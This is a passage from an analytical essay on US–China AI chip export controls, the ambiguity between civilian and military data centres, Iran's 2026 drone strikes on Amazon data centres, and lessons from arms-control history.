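The October 2022 rule largely abandoned the attempt to distinguish civilian from military buyers. The Commerce Department had long controlled chips designed or modified for weapons, but it now required licences for unmodified commercial chips above a certain performance for any buyer in China. It said China could use them to design advanced weapons, speed up military planning and commit human rights abuses. Rasser and Wolf, two specialists in export controls, concluded that the government now regarded China's ability to make such chips and supercomputers as a danger in itself, regardless of the user. An update in October 2023 cited military-civil fusion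 by name.

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have extended the controls to most of the world. It sorted countries into three tiers, with China in the lowest. To buy American chips, countries in the middle tier would have had to prevent chips from being diverted to China. The Trump administration never enforced the rule and announced in May 2025 that it would withdraw it.

### Looser rules, then tighter ones

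The United States then loosened its controls. ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026) dates the change to an October 2025 meeting between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping in South Korea. In December, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers if 25 per cent of the proceeds went to the US government. A rule issued in January 2026 let officials consider licences for the H200 and similar chips case by case.

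By June the Commerce Department was closing what it called loopholes in the chip controls, according to Global Times' *China urges US to correct erroneous practices* (2026). Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026) reports that in October the US government ordered its civilian agencies to stop using AI products from Chinese companies. Like the chip controls, which were not limited to Chinese military buyers, the order extended well beyond military use.

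Chinese companies that could not import the best chips had been able to rent time on them in other countries. On 16 November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security published a rule to restrict this, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). The rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any foreign data centre that will provide a significant volume of computing power to companies headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. Data centres that already serve such companies have 90 days to get a licence. The rule adds a licence requirement for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the government sees a high risk of re-export. Chips going to American companies in those countries are exempt if the supplier reports the shipments. The rule also formally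 repeals the AI Diffusion Rule.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide, adds that the rule makes it harder for some chip designers to show that the advanced chips they order from foreign factories fall outside the controls. So the American government now controls the sale and rental of chips and part of their design and manufacture.

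Under this rule, a supplier needs the same kind of licence whether the customer training a large model abroad is a Chinese hospital group or a Chinese missile laboratory. The requirement depends on the customer's nationality and the amount of computing, and officials consider military ties when they review each application. The rule makes one exception for civilian use, which covers commercial recommender systems (those that choose products for shoppers or posts for social media users), because the government considers them a smaller threat.

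That exception will be hard to police. The government expects data centres to investigate their customers, including indirect owners, but a customer could rent chips for a recommender system and then use them to train something else. Detectors like those Gargiulo and Kulp tested might identify large-scale training, but that would not by itself show misuse, because recommender systems need training too.

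Smuggling also weakens the controls. *No Red Flags* (2026), by Nanos, Patel and Sherman of SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells data on the chip industry, estimates that restricted Nvidia chips with a total power of more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China. Part of the evidence is that China records 75 times as much server value arriving from Taiwan as Taiwan records sending to China. China classifies goods by where they were made and Taiwan by where they are being shipped, so a Taiwanese server that travels through Malaysia appears only in the Chinese figure. The category includes ordinary servers, which are legal to sell, but the machines passing through Malaysia and Indonesia cost roughly $350,000 to $450,000 each on average, and SemiAnalysis argues that only AI servers are that expensive.

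If the estimate is even roughly right, American officials have another reason to distrust civilian buyers, because some of the smuggled chips presumably went through companies that looked harmless. The response has also affected other companies in the region. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia asked manufacturers to halt AI server shipments to the four Southeast Asian countries in the rule, and that banks there have put loans for related projects on hold. They also point out that a Chinese company can still legally build a data centre in the United States and use it from abroad.

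### Did ambiguity cause the controls?

Kot studied a single case, American export controls on China since the 1950s, using process tracing, which means following events in order and looking for evidence of each link in a proposed chain of causes. Kot expected controls to tighten when Americans saw China's army and civilian industry as more closely joined, and when they saw Chinese companies as more obedient to the state. The history largely fits both expectations, but one decade suggests that the explanation is incomplete.

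In 1984 Ronald Reagan made China eligible for certain official US military sales, and over the following years China bought torpedoes, radar for locating enemy artillery, equipment for making shells, and help with modernising its fighter aircraft. Washington also let American companies sell China many more computers and machines for making semiconductors. A former American official recalled that the looser controls were "overwhelmingly strategic" and had nothing to do with commerce. The United States wanted a stronger China to balance the Soviet Union, so it had no reason to care whether China used the computers for civilian or military purposes.

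| Period | Relations with China | How separate civilian and military buyers seemed | American policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1950s and 1960s | Hostile | Hardly separate at all | Embargo |
| 1980s | Partners against the Soviet Union | Of little concern | Dual-use goods and some arms |
| 1990s and 2000s | Strained | Fairly separate | Dual-use goods, mainly for civilian buyers |
| 2019 to mid-2025 | Hostile | Less and less separate | Many more listings, then country-wide controls |
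| December 2025 to January 2026 | Truce | No clear change | Some advanced chips for approved customers |
| November 2026 | Truce, with disputes over technology | No clear change | Controls on remote access |

Taiwan's lead in chipmaking causes Washington little alarm. This also suggests that a government starts worrying about whether it can tell civilian from military uses only once it sees the other country as a possible enemy.

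The 1990s are the best evidence that US export controls depend on distinguishability as well as hostility. The United States loosened its dual-use controls even though relations with China had worsened after 1989 and China held shows of force near Taiwan in 1995 and 1996. At the time, Chinese leaders were encouraging private business and turning state enterprises into corporations, so companies looked more independent of the government.

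The distinction between civilian and military buyers may have been partly a way to justify trade that Americans already wanted. COCOM, through which Western countries had coordinated their export controls, dissolved in 1994, and its replacement was voluntary. European companies were willing to sell to China, so refusing to sell would have lost American companies business without keeping much from China. Kot describes a group of officials, known as the "Run Faster" coalition, who argued that American security depended on the technology industry's profits and that the country should stay ahead by innovating. Their argument worked only if the goods did not directly help the PLA.

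In the last chapter of the thesis, Kot considers the objection that hostility toward China explains both support for export controls and suspicion of Chinese companies. An American who sees China as a threat may want tighter controls and may also be quicker to see a Chinese company as an arm of the military, so the two would rise together even if neither caused the other. The ideal test would compare two periods of equal hostility, one in which China's civilian and military sectors looked more separate than in the other. If controls were looser when the sectors looked more separate, distinguishability would have an effect of its own. Kot doubts that two such periods exist.

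Kot regards distinguishability as partly a matter of interpretation, so it depends in part on how suspicious the observer is. On this view, fear of China makes its companies look military, while real features such as party cells and military-civil fusion make the fear more convincing. This is plausible, but it makes the theory hard to refute, because almost any mixture of hostility and ambiguity would fit it.

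Washington loosened its chip controls in December 2025, when Trump approved H200 sales to China, and tightened them again in November 2026. Nothing suggests that Chinese companies became more independent of the army between 2022 and the first change, or less independent in the months before the second. Ambiguity about which companies serve the army may help explain why the controls cover so many civilian ones, but a bargain with Xi, fear of smuggling and politics in Washington explain the timing much better.

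### Security or economic primacy?

Critics of the October 2022 controls suspected that the military argument hid an economic aim. Jon Bateman, whom Kot quotes, wrote that the economic costs would be out of proportion to Washington's military and intelligence concerns, and that the rules would block China from becoming an advanced economic equal. Kennedy and Lim (2018) had theorised that a rising state needs new technology to keep growing, and that a dominant state that wants to keep its position will try to cut off the supply. On that account, proof that a Chinese data centre was civilian would not reassure Washington, because a successful Chinese civilian industry would itself threaten the US position.

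Kot accepts that the United States and China might race to develop AI even if they had no military quarrel. The United States had bitter economic disputes with Japan in the 1980s, although Japan was a close military ally. Western governments now restrict Chinese electric cars, whose only obvious security risk is the data their sensors collect.

If the controls are motivated by security, the United States should be expected to spare technology with little military value, whereas if the motive is economic, it should be expected to restrict whatever matters most to Chinese growth. The exception for recommender systems favours the security explanation, since online shopping and social media are large and profitable industries. But the rule still covers the training of advanced models, which fits both explanations because such models could matter more than those industries to both the Chinese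 economy and the army. Rasser and Wolf's reading of the 2022 rule also fits both. If the mere existence of an advanced Chinese chip industry is the danger, knowing who uses the chips makes little difference.

Neither concern about the PLA nor a desire to slow the Chinese economy explains the H200 decision well. If the chips would strengthen the PLA, receiving a quarter of the price would hardly make the United States safer, and a government determined to slow the Chinese economy would not have allowed the sales. Trump may have wanted revenue or a better relationship with Xi, or companies that wanted to sell the chips may have persuaded him. In *Trading with the Enemy* (2016), Hugo Meijer describes American policy as a long contest between supporters of tight controls, supporters of trade and the "Run Faster" group. If that contest decides policy, a foreign government would be wrong to assume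 that each new rule reflects a considered aim of the United States as a whole.

### How Chinese officials describe American policy

Chinese officials publicly describe the controls as an attempt to hold China back. On 17 November 2026, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun accused the United States of stretching the idea of national security and "unjustifiably suppressing" China's high-tech industries. Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026) also reports Guo's complaint that the remote-access rule interfered with trade between China and other countries. The commerce ministry made similar points the same day and threatened countermeasures if the United States persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). Both outlets are state media and carry the official position.

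These complaints match the third step of the spiral, in which the rival sees a security measure as economic containment. But they are about trade, supply chains and the right to develop, and neither spokesperson mentioned the military use of American AI. In public at least, Beijing objected to Washington's treatment of Chinese companies, not to the ambiguity of American data centres. Officials might have made the same complaints whatever their leaders privately believed, since accusing Washington of economic bullying is likely to win sympathy in Malaysia or Brazil.

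There is less evidence on what Chinese strategists think of American commercial AI. Kot names this as a weakness of the thesis and offers two leads for later research. The first is that in Marxist theory, political and economic power are not separate. *The Communist Manifesto* calls the modern state a committee for managing the affairs of the bourgeoisie, and anyone who took that literally would think an American company's independence from its government means little. The second is that Chinese planners took the American defence industry as a model, and Kot thinks they probably saw its close ties with civilian companies as a strength to copy. Together with Xiao's finding about Google DeepMind, these leads suggest that many Chinese specialists assume American commercial AI is available to the American military, and the Pentagon's contracts with AI companies give them good reason to.

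A careful Chinese analyst should nevertheless learn little about American aims from the chip controls alone. The United States would restrict chip exports to the whole country if it feared only the PLA but could not tell the PLA's suppliers from other companies. It would also do so if it wanted to remain the leading economy. As in the earlier example of landing ships and data centres, evidence that either motive would produce should barely change the analyst's view. The controls are as ambiguous to Beijing as Chinese data centres are to Washington. They still do damage, and a government may respond to that damage without deciding what motivated the controls.

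American assurances have not helped much. Janet Yellen, then treasury secretary, said in 2023 that the controls were not meant to stifle China's economic modernisation, but a government with that aim would have denied it too. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews work by Boudreaux and colleagues on the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal to put dangerous nuclear activities under international control. They conclude that the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it looked like a way to make American nuclear dominance permanent, and they argue that rivals will not consider a proposal fair if it locks in one country's lead. The chip controls are even harder to present as fair because, unlike the Baruch Plan, they offer nothing in return and do not require the other side's consent.

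### China's countermeasures

China's most direct response has been to restrict mineral exports. In 2023, it began requiring export licences for gallium and germanium, two metals used in semiconductors. In December 2024, a day after Washington announced new chip controls and Entity List additions, the Chinese commerce ministry issued Announcement No. 46. Its first clause bans exports of dual-use goods to American military users or for military purposes. According to Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items* (2026), the second clause bans in principle exports of dual-use gallium, germanium, antimony and very hard materials to the United States, whoever the buyer is, and orders stricter checks on graphite.

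The second clause restricts both civilian and military buyers in the US, as the October 2022 rule did in China. For example, makers of phone chargers lose access to gallium along with makers of radar. The timing also makes this the clearest example of one side's restriction following directly from the other's.

After Trump and Xi met in South Korea, China suspended the second clause for a year, starting in November 2025, but kept the first. China thus returned, at least for now, to treating civilian and military buyers separately, although the American civilian and military sectors are no easier to separate than they were in 2024. The choice suggests that a government can accept an imperfect distinction when it wants better relations, though it may also want the export sales.

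China has also responded by making more of what it can no longer buy. Kot expected the two countries to rely more on industrial policy as they traded less technology, because each would have fewer supplies to withhold from the other. In June 2026 Global Times promoted a commentary titled "Higher walls, stronger innovation", which expresses a common official view that American restrictions spur Chinese industry. Domestic production does not directly harm the United States, but it would reduce Washington's leverage. It would also make Chinese chip supplies harder for outsiders to count, since the chips would no longer pass through foreign companies or appear in customs records.

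### The November 2026 summit

The remote-access rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump met Xi in Shenzhen. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes a warm meeting that left the disputes over chips and export controls unresolved. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said afterwards that the leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The Chinese account of the talks also included a promise of more cooperation on AI.

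An agreement about human involvement could reduce the danger of accidental war, but it would not separate civilian from military computing. Outsiders would also find it very hard to check whether a person had really taken part in a decision.

Five days later, Beijing extended its suspension of the minerals ban until 27 January 2027, but kept the ban on sales to the American military. The suspension had been about to expire, and letting it lapse would have been an easy way to retaliate. Beijing had threatened countermeasures the week before. Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) quotes Zhou Mi, a researcher at a trade policy academy in Beijing, who called the extension a sign of goodwill and flexibility.

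This restraint is hard to explain if each restriction automatically produces another. In China Money Network's *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (2026), Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, says officials in Beijing blame the latest controls on divisions inside the Trump administration, so they have a reason to protect their relationship with the president. She thinks China needs to stop "this spiral of additional export controls". A press release from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), gives some support to the idea of a divided administration. It says the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed its release.

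Models of the security dilemma usually treat a state as a single actor, so a hostile act makes its rivals more suspicious of the whole government. If Chinese leaders believe that one faction wrote the rule, they can resent it without changing their view of Trump. That may slow a spiral, but it also makes peace depend on one person. Trump said in Shenzhen that there would never be a problem as long as he and Xi were in charge, an assurance that does not cover their successors.

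Beijing may also have held back because it expects to need the threat later. It suspended the minerals ban for a year in 2025 but for only two months in 2026. The trade truce runs out on 10 January, and if the two governments don't renew it, China can let the ban return 17 days later without announcing anything new. Analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) think the chip controls, an unfinished tariff deal and changing politics in Washington will all test the truce. Nanos and colleagues expect Congress to consider further chip restrictions.

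## Why ambiguity can make a buildup less threatening

A government that cannot tell a rival's military data centres from its commercial ones may restrict both, as Washington did with chip exports. It may also conclude that the data centres are commercial and that it does not need to respond. Four considerations support this calmer reaction: companies have their own reasons to build, leaders would find it hard to justify attacking something that looks commercial, armies need time to turn a model into a usable force, and the resulting force may help defenders more than attackers.

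### A commercial reason to build

An AI company that builds too few data centres may lose customers to one that builds more, whereas a landing ship earns no money in peacetime. CEPA, a Washington think tank, argues that profit drives AI development, that the leading companies are not building weapons, and that revenue and market share are the most reliable measures of their success. A rival state can therefore explain most of the construction by commercial competition rather than preparation for war.

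The American defence analyst Paul Scharre went further in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) and argued that there was no AI arms race. He used Michael Wallace's 1979 definition, under which an arms race occurs only when comparable countries with closely linked foreign and defence policies increase their military spending abnormally fast at the same time. The growth must also come from military competition rather than domestic forces outside the rivalry. Wallace treated growth of 4 or 5 per cent a year after inflation as normal and put growth in arms races above 10 per cent, sometimes as high as 25.

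Scharre accepted that the United States and China arguably met the conditions about power and policy, but they did not meet the one about spending. Bloomberg Government estimated that the Pentagon spent $5 billion on AI research and development in fiscal year 2020, about 0.7 per cent of its budget. In a later interview with Rodriguez, Scharre put AI's share at roughly 1 per cent. For AI alone to raise a $700 billion budget by 10 per cent, AI spending would have to rise from $5 billion to $75 billion in one year. Private investment is much larger, but Scharre argued that counting it would make "arms race" an even worse description, because most of it does not go into weapons.

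Military budgets are a better test for an arms race in battleships than for one in AI, though. Customers and investors pay for most of the development of the models that armies use, so two countries could compete hard in military AI while their defence budgets grew at a normal rate. Scharre himself thought the competition dangerous and called it a security dilemma. For example, if one army automates its decisions to react faster, others may have to do the same to keep up, leaving every side with less human control over a war than it wanted.

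Economic growth can also shift the balance of power just as much when its motive is peaceful. Most of the factory owners behind Britain and Germany's growth in the nineteenth century were only trying to make money. Scharre notes that national product per head more than doubled in both countries between 1830 and 1890 but rose only 7 per cent in Russia, and that by 1914 Europeans occupied or controlled over 80 per cent of the world's land.

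American leaders have weakened the commercial explanation for AI investment by describing AI as a contest between countries. Hegseth, whose January 2026 strategy told the armed forces to become "AI-first", called military AI a race in which "speed wins", as Lawfare reports. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung collect more examples in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. In 2024 a congressional commission recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match or exceed people at a broad range of tasks. In August 2026 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, wrote that it was important to slow geopolitical rivals.

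A Chinese analyst who reads these statements has less reason to treat American data centres as ordinary business. Lawfare notes that people in Congress and the private sector often invoke a race with China to argue for light regulation of AI, and a careful analyst would discount their statements for that reason. The same language is much harder to discount when it comes from the head of the Pentagon.

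### Attacking what looks like ordinary business

A country that fears a rival will take the lead in AI could try to destroy the rival's programme first. Rendall and colleagues doubt that the United States or China would do this to the other. Leaders are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they have concrete evidence of it. Cyberattacks might not stop the programme, and bombing the data centres would mean attacking a nuclear-armed country. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either country going to war over activity that is "ostensibly harmless".

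In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND, Burdette and Demelash (2025) reached a similar conclusion about AGI. After working through three scenarios, they judged the absolute probability of war to be low. They thought an attack by a country trying to keep its AGI monopoly was more likely than an attack to stop a rival from getting one.

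*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, by a RAND researcher, gives practical reasons to doubt that either country would attack to stop the other's AI progress. Without nuclear weapons, neither could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland. Neither is likely to have good enough intelligence on the other's progress to justify starting a war, and there is no obvious threshold at which to attack. A data centre becomes more useful to an army gradually, as its owner adds chips and better models, unlike a missile site, which becomes more dangerous on the day the missiles arrive.

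Ambiguity accounts for only part of this restraint, since nuclear weapons would also deter an attack on a laboratory that everyone knew was military. Ambiguity matters more to the missing threshold and to whether leaders could justify a war to voters and allies. Import AI, a newsletter about AI research, highlights another factor from a revised version of the RAND paper: whether leaders believe that powerful AI is coming. If they attack only when they believe this, their disbelief may protect data centres more than ambiguity does, and they can change their minds quickly.

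IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* finds that influential people in China are more sceptical than those in the United States that language models will lead to superintelligence. But it expects security at US projects to be too weak to stop China from following their technical progress. Chinese leaders could therefore learn of a breakthrough while the data centre still looked commercial from outside. Rendall and colleagues think clear evidence that a rival's AI was rapidly improving itself would make a state especially likely to risk nuclear war, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis.

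### Data centres in the war with Iran

The United States and Israel began attacking Iran on 28 February 2026, and the next day Iranian drones hit Amazon's data centres in the Gulf. Fortune (2026) reports that Amazon confirmed drones had "directly struck" two sites in the United Arab Emirates and that another had landed near a site in Bahrain and damaged it. *Clouds of war* (2026), by the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, describes this as the first documented case of a military operation deliberately targeting commercial data centres.

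The strikes interrupted banking, payments and delivery apps across the region, according to *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026). *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reports that six months after the strikes, Amazon gave up on restoring data held only in one of its three UAE zones, and that its Bahrain region was effectively offline.

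Iran struck again on 1 April. Bahrain's interior ministry confirmed a fire at an Amazon facility after the attack, according to News On AIR's *Iran strikes Amazon Web Services facility in Bahrain* (2026). On 2 April the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces, claimed to have hit an Oracle data centre in Dubai. In July it claimed another attack on Amazon in Bahrain.

Data centres in Iran came under attack too. *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (Moffet and Travers, 2026) reports that American and Israeli forces bombed at least two in Tehran on 5 March. Six days later a missile, apparently American or Israeli, hit a data centre belonging to the state-run Bank Sepah.

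Iran gave different reasons for its strikes, and only its explanation in March depended on what the data centres' computers were doing. After that month's attacks, the Fars news agency said that Iran had targeted the Bahrain site to identify the role of such centres in supporting "the enemy's military and intelligence activities". On 2 April the Guard Corps called its attacks a response to the killing of Iranians, according to bne IntelliNews' *IRGC claims strikes on Oracle and Amazon data centres* (2026). In July it cited American strikes on the construction site of a nuclear power plant, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *IRGC Attacks Amazon Data Center in Bahrain* (2026).

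That explanation is plausible but unproven. Kahn notes that the American military runs some of its work on Amazon's cloud, including Claude for some intelligence tasks, but the public doesn't know whether the strikes affected any of it. Dennis Murphy, a researcher at Georgia Tech, doubts the explanation in NDTV's *Why Iran's Drone Strikes On Data Centres Signal A New War Frontier*. He cites researchers at Just Security, a website on law and security, who noted that American rules keep government and military data in the United States or on military bases unless someone authorises an exception. Murphy suggests that Iran may have wanted to punish the UAE for its ties to the United States or to unsettle the world economy. Or it may have hit the data centres simply because they were large and fragile and had no air defences of their own.

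Iran probably could not have determined before attacking whether its enemy's military used the data centres. *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, published by the London defence think tank RUSI, argues that armed forces cannot reliably tell whether, or how much, an enemy uses a very large commercial data centre. Lawfare explains that software may be all that separates military from civilian data on the same machines. An attacker can then argue that the whole building contributes to the war. Iran used this ambiguity to justify attacking rather than as a reason to hesitate. According to The Intercept (2026), an Iranian news agency later extended the argument to sites run by Microsoft, Google and others, calling them "Enemy Technology Infrastructure".

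The case is weaker evidence about how a war between the United States and China might start. Iran was already under attack, its targets were in countries without nuclear weapons, and it did not cite slowing anyone's AI research as a reason. The case therefore does not reduce the doubts about a preventive attack in peacetime. But if the two countries were already fighting, over Taiwan for example, having civilian customers would probably not protect a data centre from attack.

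### From a model to a usable force

Even a hostile country needs time to adapt its commercial AI for fighting, and rivals can use that time to respond. Besides the testing, integration and training that Hickey described, an army has to gather its own data and revise its doctrine (its principles for how units fight). Rodriguez reports that Scharre calls the American rivalry with China an "adoption competition", in which the two countries are really competing over whose organisational culture can use the technology successfully. Rendall and colleagues mention a similar argument from sceptics of rapid change, that even brilliant ideas have to go through procurement and production.

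Testing alone can take a long time, and skipping it can be deadly. In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, Scharre gives the example of the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft with tilting rotors. Under time pressure, the programme carried out only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow condition. That condition caused a crash in April 2000 that killed 19 people. Scharre also cites a 2017 report by the Pentagon's JASON advisory group, which found that neural networks were not yet reliable and were hard to check. Models have improved greatly since then, but an army still has to find out how they behave when an enemy tries to fool them.

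Suppose converting a civilian AI system to military use takes 30 months, including three to adapt the model. A model that needed no adaptation would save only a tenth of the time, because better models do little to shorten the other steps.

However, most of these delays apply to the first conversion. Once an army has connected one model to its networks and trained people to use it, it can often switch to a better one without repeating all the work. The Pentagon's goal is 30 days, and even switching away from Claude took only months. General-purpose models can also do part of the integration themselves, because they follow instructions in ordinary language and can write software that links them to other programs.

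According to Kahn, several news organisations reported that American forces used Claude in the war with Iran for intelligence assessments, target identification and battle simulations. Buzatu writes in *Bombing Clouds* that AI-assisted systems reportedly helped identify and prioritise about 1,000 targets in 24 hours. The war came about two years after Claude's first military uses in 2024.

Civilian AI needs the least conversion for use in cyber operations. A model that finds flaws in a bank's software for the bank's engineers can find the same flaws for an attacker, who needs no vehicles or ammunition. Rodriguez reports that Scharre expects the fastest and most dangerous adoption of AI to be in cyberwarfare, because it is free of the logistics that slow physical war.

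A rival's warning time is the time conversion takes minus the time the rival needs to notice it. If an army needs 18 months to field a new kind of drone and a rival notices after six, the rival has a year to respond. A cyber unit that needs only two months will have been ready for four by the time a rival notices at six months. Fear can also shorten conversion time. Hegseth has written that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh the risks of "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not quite do what people intend. Armies that think this way will test less and convert faster, so rivals will get less warning when relations are at their worst.

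### Whether AI favours attack or defence

If defence has the advantage, a government can misjudge a rival's data centre and still have time to correct the mistake. The evidence on whether AI favours defence differs between cyber operations, drones and nuclear forces.

In cyber operations, both sides can use AI to look for flaws in software. *Deception and Detection*, which argues that defenders have an advantage, emphasises that they own the system and can repair it. But an attacker needs only one unrepaired machine. Suppose an attacker takes 20 days to exploit a newly published flaw and a hospital takes 30 days to install the repair, leaving it exposed for ten days. If AI cuts the attacker's time to two days and the hospital's to eight, the exposure falls to six days. But if the hospital can't interrupt its equipment and still takes 30 days, it is exposed for 28.

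The same technology could therefore favour defence at a well-run bank and attack at a poorly run power company. Even if defenders had a general advantage, a government would still need to know how well its weakest important systems can keep up. Rendall and colleagues add that a country could enter a confrontation without knowing that a secret cyberattack had already compromised its systems.

Interception rates can overstate how well defenders fare against drones, because the few that get through can do serious damage. Iran launched thousands of missiles and drones at the UAE and Bahrain, and Murphy reports that defences stopped the vast majority, but the few that hit data centres did damage that Amazon could not undo. If a defender stops 95 per cent of 2,000 drones, 100 still arrive. Data centres depend on exposed equipment, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, whom Kahn quotes,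 said that knocking out some of the cooling units could take a site fully offline.

These results are easier to apply to punishment than to conquest. Iran could use drones to damage its neighbours' economies but not to seize their territory. The results are also better evidence about cheap drones than about AI, because a basic Shahed, the Iranian model used in the March strikes, flies to coordinates that its crew enters before launch.

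Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, found the same limitation in evidence about how drone warfare spreads. Drug cartels in Mexico carried out five drone attacks in 2020 and 233 in 2022, but the skills that spread were human, not AI. Kempkey and colleagues expect smaller wars to speed up military competition in AI by showing what works in battle. They think the effect of this on the likelihood of war between great powers depends partly on whether the new technology favours attack or defence, which they leave open.

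For the United States and China, nuclear forces matter most. Some analysts fear that AI could find submarines and mobile missile launchers, or make missile defence almost perfect, so that one country could attack without suffering unacceptable retaliation. James Fearon disagrees in a chapter of Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025). According to Rendall and colleagues, he argues that countermeasures could defeat such tracking and missile defences, and that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome those countermeasures.

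The arithmetic supports Fearon's argument, because a few surviving weapons can do enormous damage. Suppose a country has 200 warheads, and an attacker has a 95 per cent chance of destroying each one. On average, ten survive. If that chance rises to 99.5 per cent, and the outcomes are independent, there is still a 63 per cent chance that at least one survives.

Pimpale argues the opposite in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* by combining several improvements. Satellites would locate submarines and launchers, more precise missiles would destroy them, and defences would stop most of the retaliation. In the same example, an attacker that destroyed only 95 per cent of the warheads but could shoot down nine in ten of the rest would again face a 63 per cent chance that at least one got through. Attack and missile defence together can therefore achieve what neither could alone, but both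 would have to work far better than this before an attacker could expect to escape retaliation.

Pimpale's argument also requires AI to speed up military research and make large space infrastructure dramatically cheaper. A country would then have to build and deploy the new systems. Rivals could recognise much of that work, such as interceptor tests, as military more easily than they could tell whether a data centre was. They would also have time to add decoys or hide their forces better. Fearon's view is more convincing on present evidence. It gives the United States and China a good reason to stay calm about each other's data centres, though it gives none to countries without nuclear weapons. But Rendall and colleagues warn that even a groundless fear of a first strike could make leaders quick to fire in a crisis.

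### The cost of calm

A government that has treated a rival's data centres as commercial for years may react more strongly if it learns that the rival's army has been using them. Suppose the government believes that the army uses 5 of the rival's 100 units of compute, and that there is a 31 per cent chance that the rival is expansionist. The expected threat is 5 × 0.31, or about 1.6. Then a leak reveals that the army uses 40 units.

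The secrecy is also evidence about the country's aims. If 60 per cent of expansionist states would hide such a programme and only 20 per cent of security-seeking ones would, the estimated probability that the country is expansionist rises to 57 per cent. The expected threat jumps to about 23, nearly fifteen times its earlier level. If the army's share had grown openly over five years, with no change in the estimate of the country's aims, the threat would have reached only about 12, and the rival could have adjusted each year.

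In the volume from Perry World House and RAND, the political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that ambiguity raises the risk of miscalculation and that faster progress towards AGI could improve stability by bringing clarity. But sudden clarity could itself cause a crisis, especially if it contradicts what a government has been told. In 1962, Soviet officials assured the United States that the weapons they were sending to Cuba were defensive. When President Kennedy announced a naval quarantine of the island that October, he quoted two of these assurances and called both false.

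## What rockets, satellites and nuclear reactors show

For long periods, outsiders could not tell civilian rockets, satellites and nuclear plants from military ones. This made them harder for governments to deal with than the missiles in Cuba, which were plainly weapons once American aircraft had photographed them. Rivals have therefore faced a problem similar to the one data centres pose, and researchers have studied how often they agreed on limits and how often they attacked.

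### Attempts to limit 24 technologies

Vaynman and Volpe listed all 24 kinds of weapons and weapon platforms that states have used in the modern era and checked the list against the text of every arms control agreement from 1816 to 2010. They scored each technology as high or low on distinguishability and on integration. Five technologies (rockets, spacecraft, drones, firearms and biotechnology) changed enough over time to count twice, which makes 29 episodes. The table compares their predictions with the number of episodes that produced an agreement.

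| Can outsiders tell military from civilian use? | Integration | Prediction | Episodes | With an agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Low | Best prospects: few obstacles to limits | 2 | 2 |
| Yes | High | Modest prospects: states avoid inspections or restrict them | 16 | 16, though victors imposed 3 on defeated countries |
| No | Low | Modest prospects: limits need close inspections, which states can tolerate | 6 | 3 |
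| No | High | Worst prospects: inspections close enough to work would reveal too much | 5 | 1, with no system for checking it |

The group of sixteen includes the naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 and the 1987 treaty that eliminated American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles. The naval treaties capped the tonnage of battleships and aircraft carriers without requiring shipyard inspections, because a warship was easy to recognise while under construction. The 1987 treaty allowed intrusive inspections, but only for a set period, partly because both sides worried that inspectors would observe other weapons and factories.

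All 18 episodes with recognisable military uses led to limits of some kind, compared with four of the 11 ambiguous ones. This is good evidence that distinguishability matters for arms control. The evidence on integration is much weaker. Among the ambiguous episodes, states agreed to limits in three of the six with low integration and one of the five with high integration. If integration made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large in the predicted direction about 35 per cent of the time.

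The gap also depends on a doubtful classification. Vaynman and Volpe gave chemical technology and modern biotechnology the same scores, with low military and high civilian integration, but put chemical technology in the group of six and biotechnology in the group of five. Moving chemical technology to biotechnology's group would make the results nearly the same, at two out of five and two out of six. Moving biotechnology instead would make them four out of seven and none out of four. That would leave cyber weapons, recent drones, motor vehicles and recent spacecraft in the smaller group, all of which armies and businesses both use widely, as they do AI.

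Vaynman and Volpe also graded their own theory, judging that 23 episodes strongly supported it, one moderately supported it and five were neutral. The 23 include motor vehicles, for which their summary records no attempt to reach an agreement. Their accounts of particular negotiations are more persuasive than these totals.

### Missiles and space rockets

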